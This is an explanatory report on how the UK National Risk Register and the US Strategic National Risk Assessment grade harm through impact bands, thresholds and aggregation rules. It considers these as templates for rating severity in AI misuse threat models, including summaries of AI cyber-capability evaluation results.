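# National risk registers' impact scales as templates for grading harm from AI misuse

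## What is an impact scale, and what would one do for an AI misuse threat model?

A national risk register is a government's list of the serious risks facing a country, with an assessment of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Typical entries are floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power failures. To compare such different events, officials grade them on an impact scale, which is an ordered set of levels for how much harm an event would do, regardless of how likely it is.

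People who assess the dangers of AI systems have a similar problem. They write misuse threat models, which describe how someone could use an AI system to cause harm, such as by making a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. They then have to judge how bad each outcome would be, but they have no agreed scale for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice among the large AI developers that belong to the forum, found no standard quantitative definition of severity among them. It cites the UK's risk register as an example of how a government defines a catastrophe.

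### How a register grades a risk

The UK government published its latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July 2026. It is the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment and is intended for people who plan for emergencies in businesses and voluntary organisations. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register covers 95 risks, eight of them linked scenarios.

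Officials first specify the event they are scoring, because floods, for example, range from a wet cellar to a submerged city and have no single impact. For each risk, they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

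Assessors then score likelihood and impact separately. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition explains that, for attacks, assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. They rate impact at one of five levels, from minor to catastrophic. The two scores determine the risk's position on a grid of likelihood against impact.

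Risk registers score impact and likelihood separately, rather than multiplying them into one number, because planners need both. A national power outage and a pandemic from an unknown pathogen both have the top rating on the British impact scale, but the government rates the outage as unlikely and gives the pandemic a 5–25% chance. A hospital has to size its backup generator for how long the power could be off, however unlikely such an outage is. Separate scores are also easier to correct. In 2026 the UK government raised the failure of water infrastructure to the catastrophic level after further analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. It could do this without reassessing how often water systems fail.

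### Bands, dimensions and thresholds

A flood might kill 12 people, do £3 billion of damage and leave 200,000 homes without power for four days. Assessors using an impact scale would score deaths, money and lost services separately, as three dimensions of harm. Each dimension is divided into bands with lower and upper limits. On an invented five-band scale, the 12 deaths might fall in band 2 (10 to 100 deaths), the damage in band 4 (£1 billion to £10 billion) and the power cut in band 3.

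Combining these scores into one overall score requires a rule, such as taking the average or the highest. The flood's average is 3 and its highest score is 4, but the two rules can differ much more for other events. A nerve-agent attack that killed thousands of people but damaged nothing might score 5 for deaths, 1 for money and 0 for services. Its average is 2, which would rank it below the flood, while its highest score is 5. However, the highest-score rule gives the same result to an event that scores 5 on one dimension and an event that scores 5 on all of them.

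A threshold is a single cutoff. If a law released emergency funds whenever flood damage passed £1 billion, it would treat this flood the same as one that cost £90 billion. Thresholds have the advantage of requiring agreement on only one number. Where AI developers and lawmakers have quantified harm at all, they have mostly used thresholds. The lower limit of any band on a scale can serve as a threshold, but a single threshold isn't enough to reconstruct a scale.

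Wide bands also suit rough estimates, because an assessor who is wrong by a factor of two will often still choose the right band. In the 2023 British register, each likelihood band covered chances about five times as high as the band below, and the impact scale was also logarithmic.

### What goes into a misuse threat model

"Threat modelling" has two meanings, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns against confusing. In cybersecurity, it means identifying the threats to a computer system. In AI risk management, it sometimes means identifying the threats an AI system poses to others. A misuse threat model is of this second kind and describes an actor, the steps the actor takes, a target and the resulting harm.

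Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give a worked example. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, each from a type of actor, a type of target and a "vector", their word for the sequence of steps. They graded actors on an existing five-level scale of operational capacity that runs from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5), and they dropped combinations they thought unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. For each model they then estimated four quantities, which combine roughly like this:

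expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

An impact scale grades only the last term, while the other three concern likelihood. Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the risk through all four terms, none of which dominated, so an impact scale measures only part of an AI system's effect on risk.

The size of the harm is also the part that threat models most easily leave vague. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how developers test their models for chemical and biological dangers, requires a threat model to state the type of actor, the misuse vector and the AI capabilities of concern, but not the size of the harm. Yet developers often reason backwards from the harm. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines threat modelling as identifying how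 different actors could use AI to produce specific catastrophic outcomes. The developer then tests whether its model "uniquely enables" an essential part of the path to one of them. An evaluator needs a specific outcome to start from, and "catastrophic harm from a cyberattack" is too vague because attacks of different sizes work through different mechanisms.

### One cyber scenario at two sizes

In the small version, a criminal group breaks into a single firm through a flaw in its public-facing software, copies the files and locks the firm out of them. It then demands money to restore the files and keep them private. In the large version, attackers enter a water company's office network, move from there into the systems that control pumps and treatment, and stop the supply to a region. The nine models in Murray and colleagues' work include scenarios closely resembling both. They assign the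 ransomware to an OC3 actor and the infrastructure sabotage to a more capable OC4 actor.

The harms differ greatly in severity. The firm loses money and perhaps its customers' data. The UK government says that schools, hospitals and care homes struggle to function in a water outage, and that if hundreds of thousands of customers lose supply, or the outage lasts for weeks, the usual emergency response may not cope and officials may consider evacuation. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) describes reports of cyberattacks on water systems in at least seven US states in that month.

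An evaluator would test for these two scenarios differently, and for a while in 2026 the same model got different results on the two tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had built two simulated networks for models to attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" centres on operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, Anthropic's model took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower.

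These results gave a clear warning to an evaluator worried about the locked-out firm, although the simulation had no active defenders and started the model inside the network. They showed very little about the threat to the water supply, because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower and its failure was therefore poor evidence about its skill with industrial controls. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

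The strongest models have since gone further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, compromised a better-secured network in every completed run, through routes the institute had not planted. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. They needed just over 16 minutes to get from the network's edge to the industrial controls.

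Even if the best models pass both industrial and company-network tests, the choice of test still matters for other models. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports results from the security company Frenos, which asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best American model with openly downloadable weights did so in 5.2%. A developer about to release a model like the latter would learn something from an industrial test that a company-network test might not show.

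The two tests also need different scoring. Counting completed attacks is a fair way to score the ransomware test, but it would miss some of the harm in the water test. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, as Sabin notes, so even a failed attack may disrupt a service.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that testers should put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities when the attacker they have in mind is more technically skilled. For well-organised attackers, it suggests tests that run over many sessions, with several people dividing the work. The water scenario probably calls for a test of that kind, but the ransomware scenario may not.

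To choose a test, an evaluator needs to know the kind of harm as well as its size. The Frontier Model Forum equates large-scale economic damage with tens of billions of dollars, but an attacker might do that much damage through the banks or the electricity grid, and these would need different tests. This is a reason to want a scale with several dimensions.

### Three jobs for a scale

One use of an impact scale would be to help developers decide which scenarios to test first, since they cannot test for everything. Murray and colleagues expressed all harm in US dollars for consistency, while acknowledging that attacks on infrastructure may kill people. A ranking in dollars is simple, but unless someone puts a price on lives, it counts the repair bills and lost business from a water outage and omits the patients who died. Scoring deaths separately avoids this but requires a rule for combining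 the scores. Ziosi and colleagues caution, drawing on the wider risk literature, that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare risks from different fields.

An impact scale could also help set the level of harm at which a developer must have safeguards in place. Older industries set such levels by pairing a named harm with a probability. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues recount, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers have mostly relied instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra protections whether or not anyone has estimated the resulting harm. Ziosi and colleagues object that this makes the protections hard to justify or calibrate, because nothing ties them to a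 concrete accident. An impact scale could define the harm, so that a developer might demand stronger protections for a model that could help cause a band 4 event than for one that could help cause a band 2 event. The developer would still need a probability for each event, and somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

An impact scale also lets different assessors compare results. The UK government gives this as its reason for using standard scales and terminology, which let practitioners compare one threat with another. Without a shared scale, two AI developers who each call a risk "severe" cannot tell whether they disagree. When Murray and colleagues questioned nine cybersecurity experts, the answers about AI's effect on quantities, including the harm per attack, varied much more than the answers about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Shared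 bands would show whether such experts differed by a factor of two or a factor of a hundred, though they would not make them agree. The assessors would also have to score the same kind of case, because a worst case is not comparable with a typical one.

### What the existing scales were for

The UK government wrote its register to help the country prepare for emergencies. The US Department of Homeland Security first carried out the Strategic National Risk Assessment in 2011 to identify which kinds of emergency the nation most needed to be able to handle. Health agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed pandemic severity frameworks to grade an outbreak from early data, so that officials could choose measures, such as closing schools, in proportion to its severity.

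These bodies plan for emergencies and take the hazard as given. The UK government, for example, says that it prepares for the consequences many risks share, whatever their cause. A developer is instead deciding whether to add to the hazard by releasing a new model, so it needs to know the model's marginal contribution, the part of the risk that exists only because the AI system was available. An impact scale does not measure that, because a regional water outage of a given size falls in the same band whether or not the attackers had help from AI.

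## How does the UK National Risk Register score impact?

In July 2026 the UK government added a cyberattack on data infrastructure to its register. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the scenario is a sophisticated attack on one or more colocation data centres, buildings where many companies keep their servers. The attackers copy customer data and intellectual property. Disaster recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring all the information could take years. The government gives this attack a 5–25% chance and rates its impact as moderate, the third of its five levels. Threat models of AI misuse often contain attacks of this kind, so the entry is a useful example for following the scoring process.

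### From a scenario to a score

A risk has to qualify before it is scored. A government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes the method used for an earlier edition of the classified assessment. In general, an event needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack could instead qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. Officials also tried to avoid including several events with very similar consequences, so one entry often covers several events. A threat modeller therefore can't conclude from a missing entry that the government thinks an attack is impossible or harmless.

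The department responsible for the risk then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, which it has to base on evidence such as intelligence reports, reliable data or past events. The government requires this type of scenario for every risk so that it doesn't compare the best case for one with the worst case for another. For the data centres, the department would have to decide how many sites the attackers reach, what they copy and how long customers go without service. An attack that shut every data centre in the country for a year would presumably be too extreme to count as reasonable, while one that stopped work at a single firm for a day would be too mild to test anyone's plans.

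Next come the estimates of harm. Under the method in the Inquiry's document, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment, gave each department a spreadsheet of indicators to fill in, such as deaths in the UK and the number of people needing temporary shelter. Each indicator had a score from 0 to 5, depending on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The indicators belong to seven dimensions, which the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes as follows:

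- human welfare: deaths, injuries, illness (including mental illness), evacuation and shelter
- behaviour: changes in how people act, and public outrage
- essential services: disruption to services such as healthcare, transport, energy and banking
- economy: financial damage, including lost working hours
- environment: damage to the natural or built environment, such as contamination
- security: effects on the police, armed forces, border security and criminal justice
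- international: damage to foreign relations, breaches of international law, and displacement of people

The data-centre attack would probably score highest on essential services and the economy, and at or near 0 on the environment. The scores mainly reflect harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Departments also gather evidence on whether vulnerable groups would suffer more than others, but they describe this in words instead of scoring it.

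Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the assessments, looking for gaps in the evidence and inconsistent scores. For the 2023 edition, the UK government organised some review groups by type of risk, such as cyber, and others by type of harm, such as effects on essential services or the environment. Grouping by harm is probably better for catching inconsistencies, because a reviewer who sees the essential-services scores for a flood, a strike and a cyberattack side by side can tell if one department has scored more harshly than the others.

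Officials finally combine the seven scores into one impact score from 1 to 5 and plot it on the grid against likelihood.

### The published bands

The government publishes bands for three kinds of harm. These are the ones in the 2025 edition:

| | 1 Minor | 2 Limited | 3 Moderate | 4 Significant | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | over 1,000 |
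| Casualties | 1–18 | 17–80 | 81–400 | 400–2,000 | over 2,000 |
| Economic cost | millions of pounds | tens of millions | hundreds of millions | billions | tens of billions |

The moderate level has the same upper limits in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine gives them as 200 deaths, 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The casualty bands overlap slightly as printed, but the government probably meant the first band to end at 16, since the other casualty limits are double the death limits.

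The cost bands have imprecise boundaries, but the 2020 edition had exact ones, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reprints. The lowest level covered costs under £10 million, and the other four began at £10 million, £100 million, £1 billion and £10 billion.

Both scales are logarithmic, which means that each step up multiplies the harm by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. For deaths the factor is 5, as the upper limits run 8, 40, 200 and 1,000. For money it is 10. For an event that kills more than 8 people, the level is:

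level = 1 + log₅(deaths ÷ 8), rounded up, with a maximum of 5

An attack that killed 150 people gives 1 + log₅(18.75), or about 2.8, which rounds up to level 3.

The scales for deaths and money rise by different factors, so the exchange rate they imply between lives and money changes from level to level. At the top of the minor level, 8 deaths correspond to £10 million, or £1.25 million per death. At the top of the significant level, 1,000 deaths correspond to £10 billion, or £10 million per death. Anyone who treats a 4 for deaths and a 4 for money as equally bad accepts a rate like these. However, the government doesn't present the figures as the value of a life, and they depend on comparing the tops of the bands.

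The catastrophic level, 5, has no upper limit, so an event that killed 100,000 people scores the same as one that killed 1,100. If the scale for deaths continued upward, with each level's limit five times the last, the larger event would reach level 7.

Other dimensions have no natural unit, so the 2020 edition described their levels in words. For public perception, the second level meant that tens of thousands of people felt more vulnerable, and the fourth meant that millions did. For the environment, the lowest level was contamination of a building for up to a month, and the fourth was contamination of a county or of cities for about a year. On the international dimension, damage to relations with a key ally scored higher than similar damage to relations with another partner country. The government warned readers not to treat these descriptions as criteria a risk had to meet. They show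 roughly what officials had in mind, but an outsider could not reproduce a score from them. Some of the people the Royal Academy of Engineering consulted found the whole exercise overly complex and likened it to comparing "apples and oranges".

### How seven scores become one

UK officials used to score an event from 0 to 5 on deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact, then simply take the mean, according to the government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015). An event with scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 had an overall impact of 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8.

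In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. If this means that the overall score is the highest of the seven, the same event now scores 5. But the wording could also fit other rules, such as averaging the three highest scores, which would give this event 2.3.

The government was less specific in the years between. In the document that the Covid-19 Inquiry published, it wrote that the seven dimensions "contribute to the overall impact score", which the secretariat worked out with an "impact assessment tool". It gave no formula there or in the 2023 and 2025 editions, where it said only that officials combine the scores.

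The published ratings suggest that the government had dropped the plain mean by 2025. In that year's edition, a major outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which affects farm animals, had an impact score of 4. A mean of seven scores must be at least 3.5 to round to 4. Even if the outbreak scored the maximum of 5 for economic damage, the other six dimensions, which include human welfare and security, would have to average at least 3.25. An animal disease seems unlikely to do that much harm across all six. A rule that gives most weight to the worst scores explains the rating much more easily.

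The change of rule matters more because the dimensions changed too. In 2015, deaths and injuries were two of the five scores, but they now share one dimension out of seven. An attack that scored 5 for both deaths and injuries and 0 for everything else would have had a mean of 2 under the 2015 rule. Its mean across today's seven dimensions would be only 0.7. If the government had kept the mean when it added dimensions, the most lethal attacks would have moved towards the bottom of the scale unless they also did other kinds of damage.

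The rule also determines what a reader can infer from a published score. If the highest score decides, a moderate rating means that no dimension went above 3, so the scenario should involve no more than 200 deaths. If the rating is a mean, a moderate event could have killed thousands of people, because scores of 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 also average 3. Anyone who translates the data-centre attack's moderate rating into "up to 200 deaths" is therefore assuming that the highest score decides. Even then, 200 is only a ceiling, because the rating could come entirely from the cost or the loss of services.

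### Time windows and confidence ratings

The likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%. They cover a two-year period for attacks and a five-year period for all other risks. The government plots both kinds of risk on one grid and says this allows like-for-like comparison.

The different time windows complicate such a comparison. If the yearly chance of an attack stays constant, a 25% chance over two years is about a 51% chance over five. The attack would share a column with a flood that has a 25% chance over five years, despite being about twice as likely over that period. The government chose the shorter window because threats change quickly, so it would probably object to assuming a constant chance. In 2015 it avoided the problem by plotting accidents and natural hazards on one grid and attacks on another, and it warned that the two likelihood scales were not directly comparable.

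Comparing editions raises a similar difficulty. In 2020 the same percentages referred to a single year, so a natural hazard with a steady 1.5% chance per year belonged in the third likelihood band. Over five years its chance is about 7%, which puts it in the fourth band even though the hazard has not changed.

The verbal labels can also mislead. In the 2026 guide, the UK government calls a 5–25% likelihood "high" because everything in the register is fairly unlikely and this is the second-highest band. British intelligence analysts call the same range "highly unlikely" on their own scale, which the government prints alongside the register's.

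Assessors attach a confidence rating to each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors such as world events. The main grid shows each risk as a single dot, while the page for each risk adds lines extending from the dot to show the uncertainty. For the widespread digital outage that the government added in 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. In financial terms, that impact ranges from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of pounds.

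### Grouped risks

To protect sensitive information, the government groups some risks by theme and plots each group as a single entry on the grid, using the average of its risks' likelihood and impact scores. Cyberattacks on infrastructure are one such group. The three cyberattacks added in 2026, on data infrastructure, water and policing, all have the same published rating. This probably means that the rating is for the whole group and that the assessors' scores for the attack on data infrastructure are not public.

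Averaging scores on a logarithmic scale can understate the average harm. Suppose a group contains one attack that would kill 8 people and another that would kill 2,000. Their scores for deaths are 1 and 5, which average 3, or moderate, but the average number of deaths is 1,004, which is catastrophic. In 2015, UK officials chose a position to represent the spread of each group and paid particular attention to impact, so that they did not undervalue the most serious risks. Since then, the government has begun to stress the worst consequences within a single risk, but to use the average within a group of risks.

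This grouping affects anyone using the register to judge how bad AI-assisted attacks could be, because the government groups attacks more often than other risks. The entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are somewhat more informative than those for cyberattacks, since the government divides them by size into three groups. In 2025 it rated the larger-scale group as catastrophic and the single group of infrastructure cyberattacks as moderate.

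### One scenario for each risk

Until 2023, the government based its pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) criticised the country's reliance on a single influenza scenario. There were many other candidates, since scientists in 2020 knew of more than 200 pathogens that pass from animals to humans. The Inquiry notes that these range from harmless to potentially devastating. NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS organisations, summarises the Inquiry's wider verdict as five major flaws in risk assessment that materially affected the country's preparedness.

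The government defended its influenza scenario by arguing that any new airborne pathogen would have much in common with influenza, so plans for one would largely work for the other. But for the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office replaced that scenario with a more generic pandemic that reflects a broader range of possibilities. The government also adds scenarios for a risk if their effects or the planning they need would differ substantially. For example, it now assesses coastal, river and surface-water flooding separately.

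In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 assessment method. The Academy consulted more than 130 people and organisations that produced or used the assessment. One of its objections was that a single scenario can hide part of the risk. Suppose the worst plausible attack on data centres has a 5% chance of happening and would cost £5 billion, while a smaller attack has a 60% chance and would cost £500 million. The expected costs are £250 million for the large attack and £300 million for the small one, so a register that records only the worst case leaves out more than half of the expected loss.

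The Royal Academy of Engineering also found that the method seemed to rest on an unstated assumption that a country prepared for the worst case would also cope with milder, more likely versions. This may be reasonable for floods, where the same boats and shelters work for both. It seems much weaker for cyberattacks, because a plan for bringing water to a region by tanker is of little use to a firm that has lost its files.

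The academy recommended that officials develop a range of scenarios for each risk and include them in the assessment where appropriate. This was one of 13 recommendations, and the academy says that the government implemented many of them for the 2021–22 cycle. The government also followed the recommendation to assess chronic risks through a separate process, which is why AI itself now appears on a different list from floods and cyberattacks.

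Events that happen together are harder to score. In the method the Inquiry published, officials noted which risks might share a cause or make each other worse, but scored only single events. The academy called for a cross-government study to map these connections. A cyberattack during a cold spell, when a power cut would do much more harm, would still be hard to place on a scale designed for single events.

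### Who does the scoring, and who can check it

The department that would lead the response to an emergency also writes and scores the scenario. The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that this arrangement does not suit emergencies that affect the whole country, partly because a single department has little power to coordinate the others. It recommended that the government abolish the arrangement for such emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge.

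The UK government declined and is keeping lead departments, but it is giving the Cabinet Office a stronger role. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would concentrate on restoring electricity while the Cabinet Office coordinated the response across government. On scoring, the government says it has reviewed and strengthened the national risk assessment and brought in more challenge from outside experts. These experts may well catch a poor estimate, but a department still chooses the scenario they review.

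Secrecy limits how many people can do that reviewing. During a House of Lords committee's inquiry into risk assessment, two former government chief scientific advisers were among those who called for less secrecy about emergency planning, according to Research Professional News' *Next iteration of National Security Risk Assessment could be more open*. The academy also recommended reviewing the assessment's security classification so that more experts could take part.

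The government has partly addressed the critics' concerns. In 2023 it based the public register directly on the classified assessment for the first time, and the minister responsible said it had left information out only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. These reasons are serious for attacks, because a detailed account of how a water company might fail would help attackers as well as planners. As a result, outsiders can check the scores for storms much more easily than those for cyberattacks. AI developers would face the same trade-off in deciding how much detail to publish about misuse scenarios.

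### What the grid can and cannot compare

Some of the criticism applies to every grid of likelihood against impact. The best-known case against them, risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), argues that such grids can reliably compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The grids can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes a higher rating to the smaller one.

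The British bands allow both errors. Two events with a moderate death toll and a 5–25% likelihood share a box, but one might have a 5% chance of killing 41 people (about 2 expected deaths) and the other a 25% chance of killing 200 (50 expected deaths). The second is almost 25 times worse on this measure. An event with a 5% chance of killing 201 people is rated one impact level higher, at significant, although its expected toll is only about 10, well below the 50 for the second event.

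Cox also showed that a grid can do worse than random choice when the severe risks tend to be the rare ones. This matters for a national register, where few events are both catastrophic and common. No entry in the 2026 edition has both the highest impact and the highest likelihood.

Logarithmic bands reduce the problem for deaths but not for money. Moving up one impact level multiplies deaths by about five, and moving down one likelihood band divides the chance by about five, so expected deaths stay roughly the same. But an event one level higher in cost and one band lower in likelihood has about twice the expected cost.

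Cox's argument is strongest when people use a grid to set priorities by expected harm, and matters less to a planner who needs only the impact score. But officials have also based decisions on a risk's position on the grid. Under the method the Inquiry published, they could colour the grid from green to red and use the colours to judge whether a risk needed its own plan or could rely on general ones. A small error near the edge of a band could then change what the government prepared for.

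More radically, the academy proposed replacing likelihood with preparedness. It pointed out that nobody can estimate with much confidence the likelihood of an attack that has never happened, and that attackers' capabilities change quickly. On its grid, officials would plot each risk's impact against how ready the country was to prevent it, limit it and recover from it. A risk would move across the grid as preparations improved. The academy accepted that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards and suggested trying the idea on a single risk first. The 2026 edition still plots impact against likelihood.

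## How does the US Strategic National Risk Assessment decide which events count, and why does it give no single score?

British officials combine seven scores into one for each risk in their register. The US government chose instead to report each kind of harm separately in its first Strategic National Risk Assessment, in 2011. It also set a minimum level of harm for many types of event, while the British method in the Covid-19 Inquiry's document screened risks by their likelihood.

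The assessment followed from a presidential directive of March 2011, which called on the country to prepare for the threats posing the greatest risk to its security. The findings were ready by September, and the Department of Homeland Security summarised them for the public that December in *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011). A much longer account without the classified material, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), appeared in May 2015, as did an update, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015* (2015).

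The department classified its estimates of how often attacks succeed and how many people chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks would kill, so the public figures mainly cover natural hazards and accidents. It did publish its definitions of attacks and most of its methods.

The department measured risk as an expected yearly loss, which is the number of events per year multiplied by the average harm per event. It calculated this separately for each kind of harm, so floods have one figure for deaths per year and another for dollars per year. For attacks, the frequency includes only successful ones. If AI made attackers more successful, that frequency would rise, but a reader could not tell whether attackers were succeeding more often or trying more often.

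### Acute risks only

The 2011 assessment covers 23 events: nine natural hazards, four kinds of accident and ten kinds of attack. An event qualified only if it had a clear beginning and end and was directly connected to homeland security. These criteria excluded chronic risks such as drug trafficking, intellectual property violations, cancer and car accidents.

The department left out chronic risks because the president's directive emphasised events with a definite beginning and end. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* acknowledges that chronic risks can account for more of the risk to individuals and communities than many of the events it lists.

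The same rule would cover only part of AI misuse. A single AI-assisted attack that shut down a region's water supply could qualify, but thousands of small AI-assisted frauds would not, even if they cost more in total.

In 2015 the department made an exception for climate change, which has no end point but alters the size and frequency of floods, fires and heat waves. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015* also has a separate list for accidental failures of the electricity grid and for large urban fires. These can happen on their own or result from events on the main list, as when a hurricane cuts off the power. Counting the same power cut under both headings would have inflated the total. Threat models of AI misuse can overlap similarly, since an attack on the grid might also stop water pumps and payment systems.

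### How much harm makes an event national

Many of the events also have a national-level event threshold, which is the least harm an event must do to be counted. These were the main ones in 2011:

| Event | Least harm needed |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | more than $100 million in direct economic losses |
| Cyberattack on data | $1 billion in economic losses |
| Cyberattack with physical effects | one death, or $100 million in economic losses |
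| Accidental food contamination | 100 people in hospital and a response by several states |
| Dam failure | one death |
| Armed assault or bombing | one death or injury |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | no minimum, if the attacker succeeds in releasing or detonating the weapon |

*Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* describes choosing the thresholds as one of the hardest parts of the project. The project team wanted as few thresholds as possible, but concluded that no single one would work for every hazard, because an event can test the country through any of several kinds of harm. The available data limited some of the choices, and the team ultimately relied on its own judgement.

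Food poisoning and terrorism show how that judgement worked. Unintentional food poisoning kills about 3,000 Americans a year and puts 128,000 in hospital, but the country handles nearly all of these cases routinely, so the team wanted to count only the rare outbreaks that go beyond this. It set no minimum for a chemical or radiological attack, because the psychological effect alone could make one a national event. A "dirty bomb" that scattered radioactive material and injured nobody would therefore count, even though an accidental outbreak that put 90 people in hospital would not.

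The thresholds thus depend on how unusual an event is as well as how much harm it does. When the department added droughts and winter storms in 2015, it set their threshold at $1 billion, ten times the figure for floods, because several droughts and winter storms cause hundreds of millions of dollars of damage every year. A flood that causes $500 million of damage therefore counts as a national-level event, while a winter storm that causes the same damage does not.

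Something similar may explain why a cyberattack on data had to cost ten times as much to count as one with physical effects, since expensive data breaches are more common than hacks that damage equipment. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research later borrowed the billion-dollar figure, which in 2011 applied only to attacks on data. The 2015 update has no dollar threshold for cyberattacks, because the department lacked the data to compare them with other events. It did add a threshold based on lost service, under which a physical attack on the power grid counts if at least one metropolitan area loses power for three hours or more.

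A cyberattack with physical effects qualifies for the list if it causes at least one death or at least $100 million in economic losses. This does not mean that a life is worth $100 million, because the department assigned no dollar value to deaths and never treated economic and casualty thresholds as equivalent.

### What a threshold does to the average

Reviewers of the 2011 assessment objected that its thresholds were low compared with what many people would call a catastrophe. The project team kept them low because higher thresholds leave fewer past events to learn from, which makes the estimates harder to defend. But low thresholds also lower the average harm per event, because they include smaller events.

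Suppose that five cyberattacks with physical effects happen in ten years. They kill nobody, but they cost $100 million, $150 million, $250 million, $500 million and $9 billion. An assessor could count all five, or only those that cost at least $1 billion:

| | $100 million threshold | $1 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks counted | 5 | 1 |
| Attacks per year | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average cost per attack | $2 billion | $9 billion |
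| Expected cost per year | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |

Raising the threshold makes the average attack look 4.5 times as bad, but it barely changes the expected cost per year. The reason is that the number of attacks cancels out:

expected cost per year = (attacks ÷ years) × (total cost ÷ attacks) = total cost ÷ years

The four smaller attacks add only $1 billion to a total of $10 billion, so leaving them out makes little difference. Leaving out smaller events works only when a few large ones cause most of the damage. If all five attacks had cost $500 million, the higher threshold would have excluded all of them and reduced the expected cost to zero.

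The average can also be far from any actual event, as it is here, where none of the five attacks costs close to $2 billion. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* makes the same point with ten incidents that kill an average of 22.5 people. Nine of them kill fewer than ten people each, and the tenth kills 200. Emergency services have to be ready for both the small incidents and the large one.

The same problem affects the last term in Murray and colleagues' formula, the harm per successful attack. A dataset with many minor break-ins will give a much lower figure than one limited to major incidents, even if both describe the same attackers. The number of attacks per year also depends on the threshold. In 2015 the department estimated that floods causing more than $100 million in direct losses happen about four times a year, and a threshold of $1 billion would give a lower number.

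An assessor who reports a high estimate instead of an average still has to decide how high it should be. The project team combined 173 past earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires with scenarios for rarer disasters, such as pandemics, and ranked them by deaths. About 40% of the events killed nobody. The median was two deaths, which would rate as minor on the British scale. The 95th percentile was 26 deaths, which would rate as limited, and the 99th was about 1,000, roughly the top of significant.

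The department took many of its high estimates from the 95th percentile, which it described as a common choice for a reasonable worst-case scenario. Using the 99th percentile instead would give nearly 40 times as many deaths from the same data. British departments also write reasonable worst-case scenarios, but the phrase alone doesn't specify a percentile. Anyone who uses it in a misuse threat model should therefore give a percentile, or at least state what share of successful attacks would be worse.

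### Six kinds of harm

The US assessment has six dimensions of harm, which it calls categories:

| Dimension | Measure |
|---|---|
| Deaths | number of people |
| Injuries and illnesses | number of people |
| Direct economic loss | US dollars |
| Social displacement | people forced to leave home for two days or longer |
| Psychological distress | an index based on deaths, injuries and displacement |
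| Environmental harm | an expert rating of minimal, low, moderate or high |

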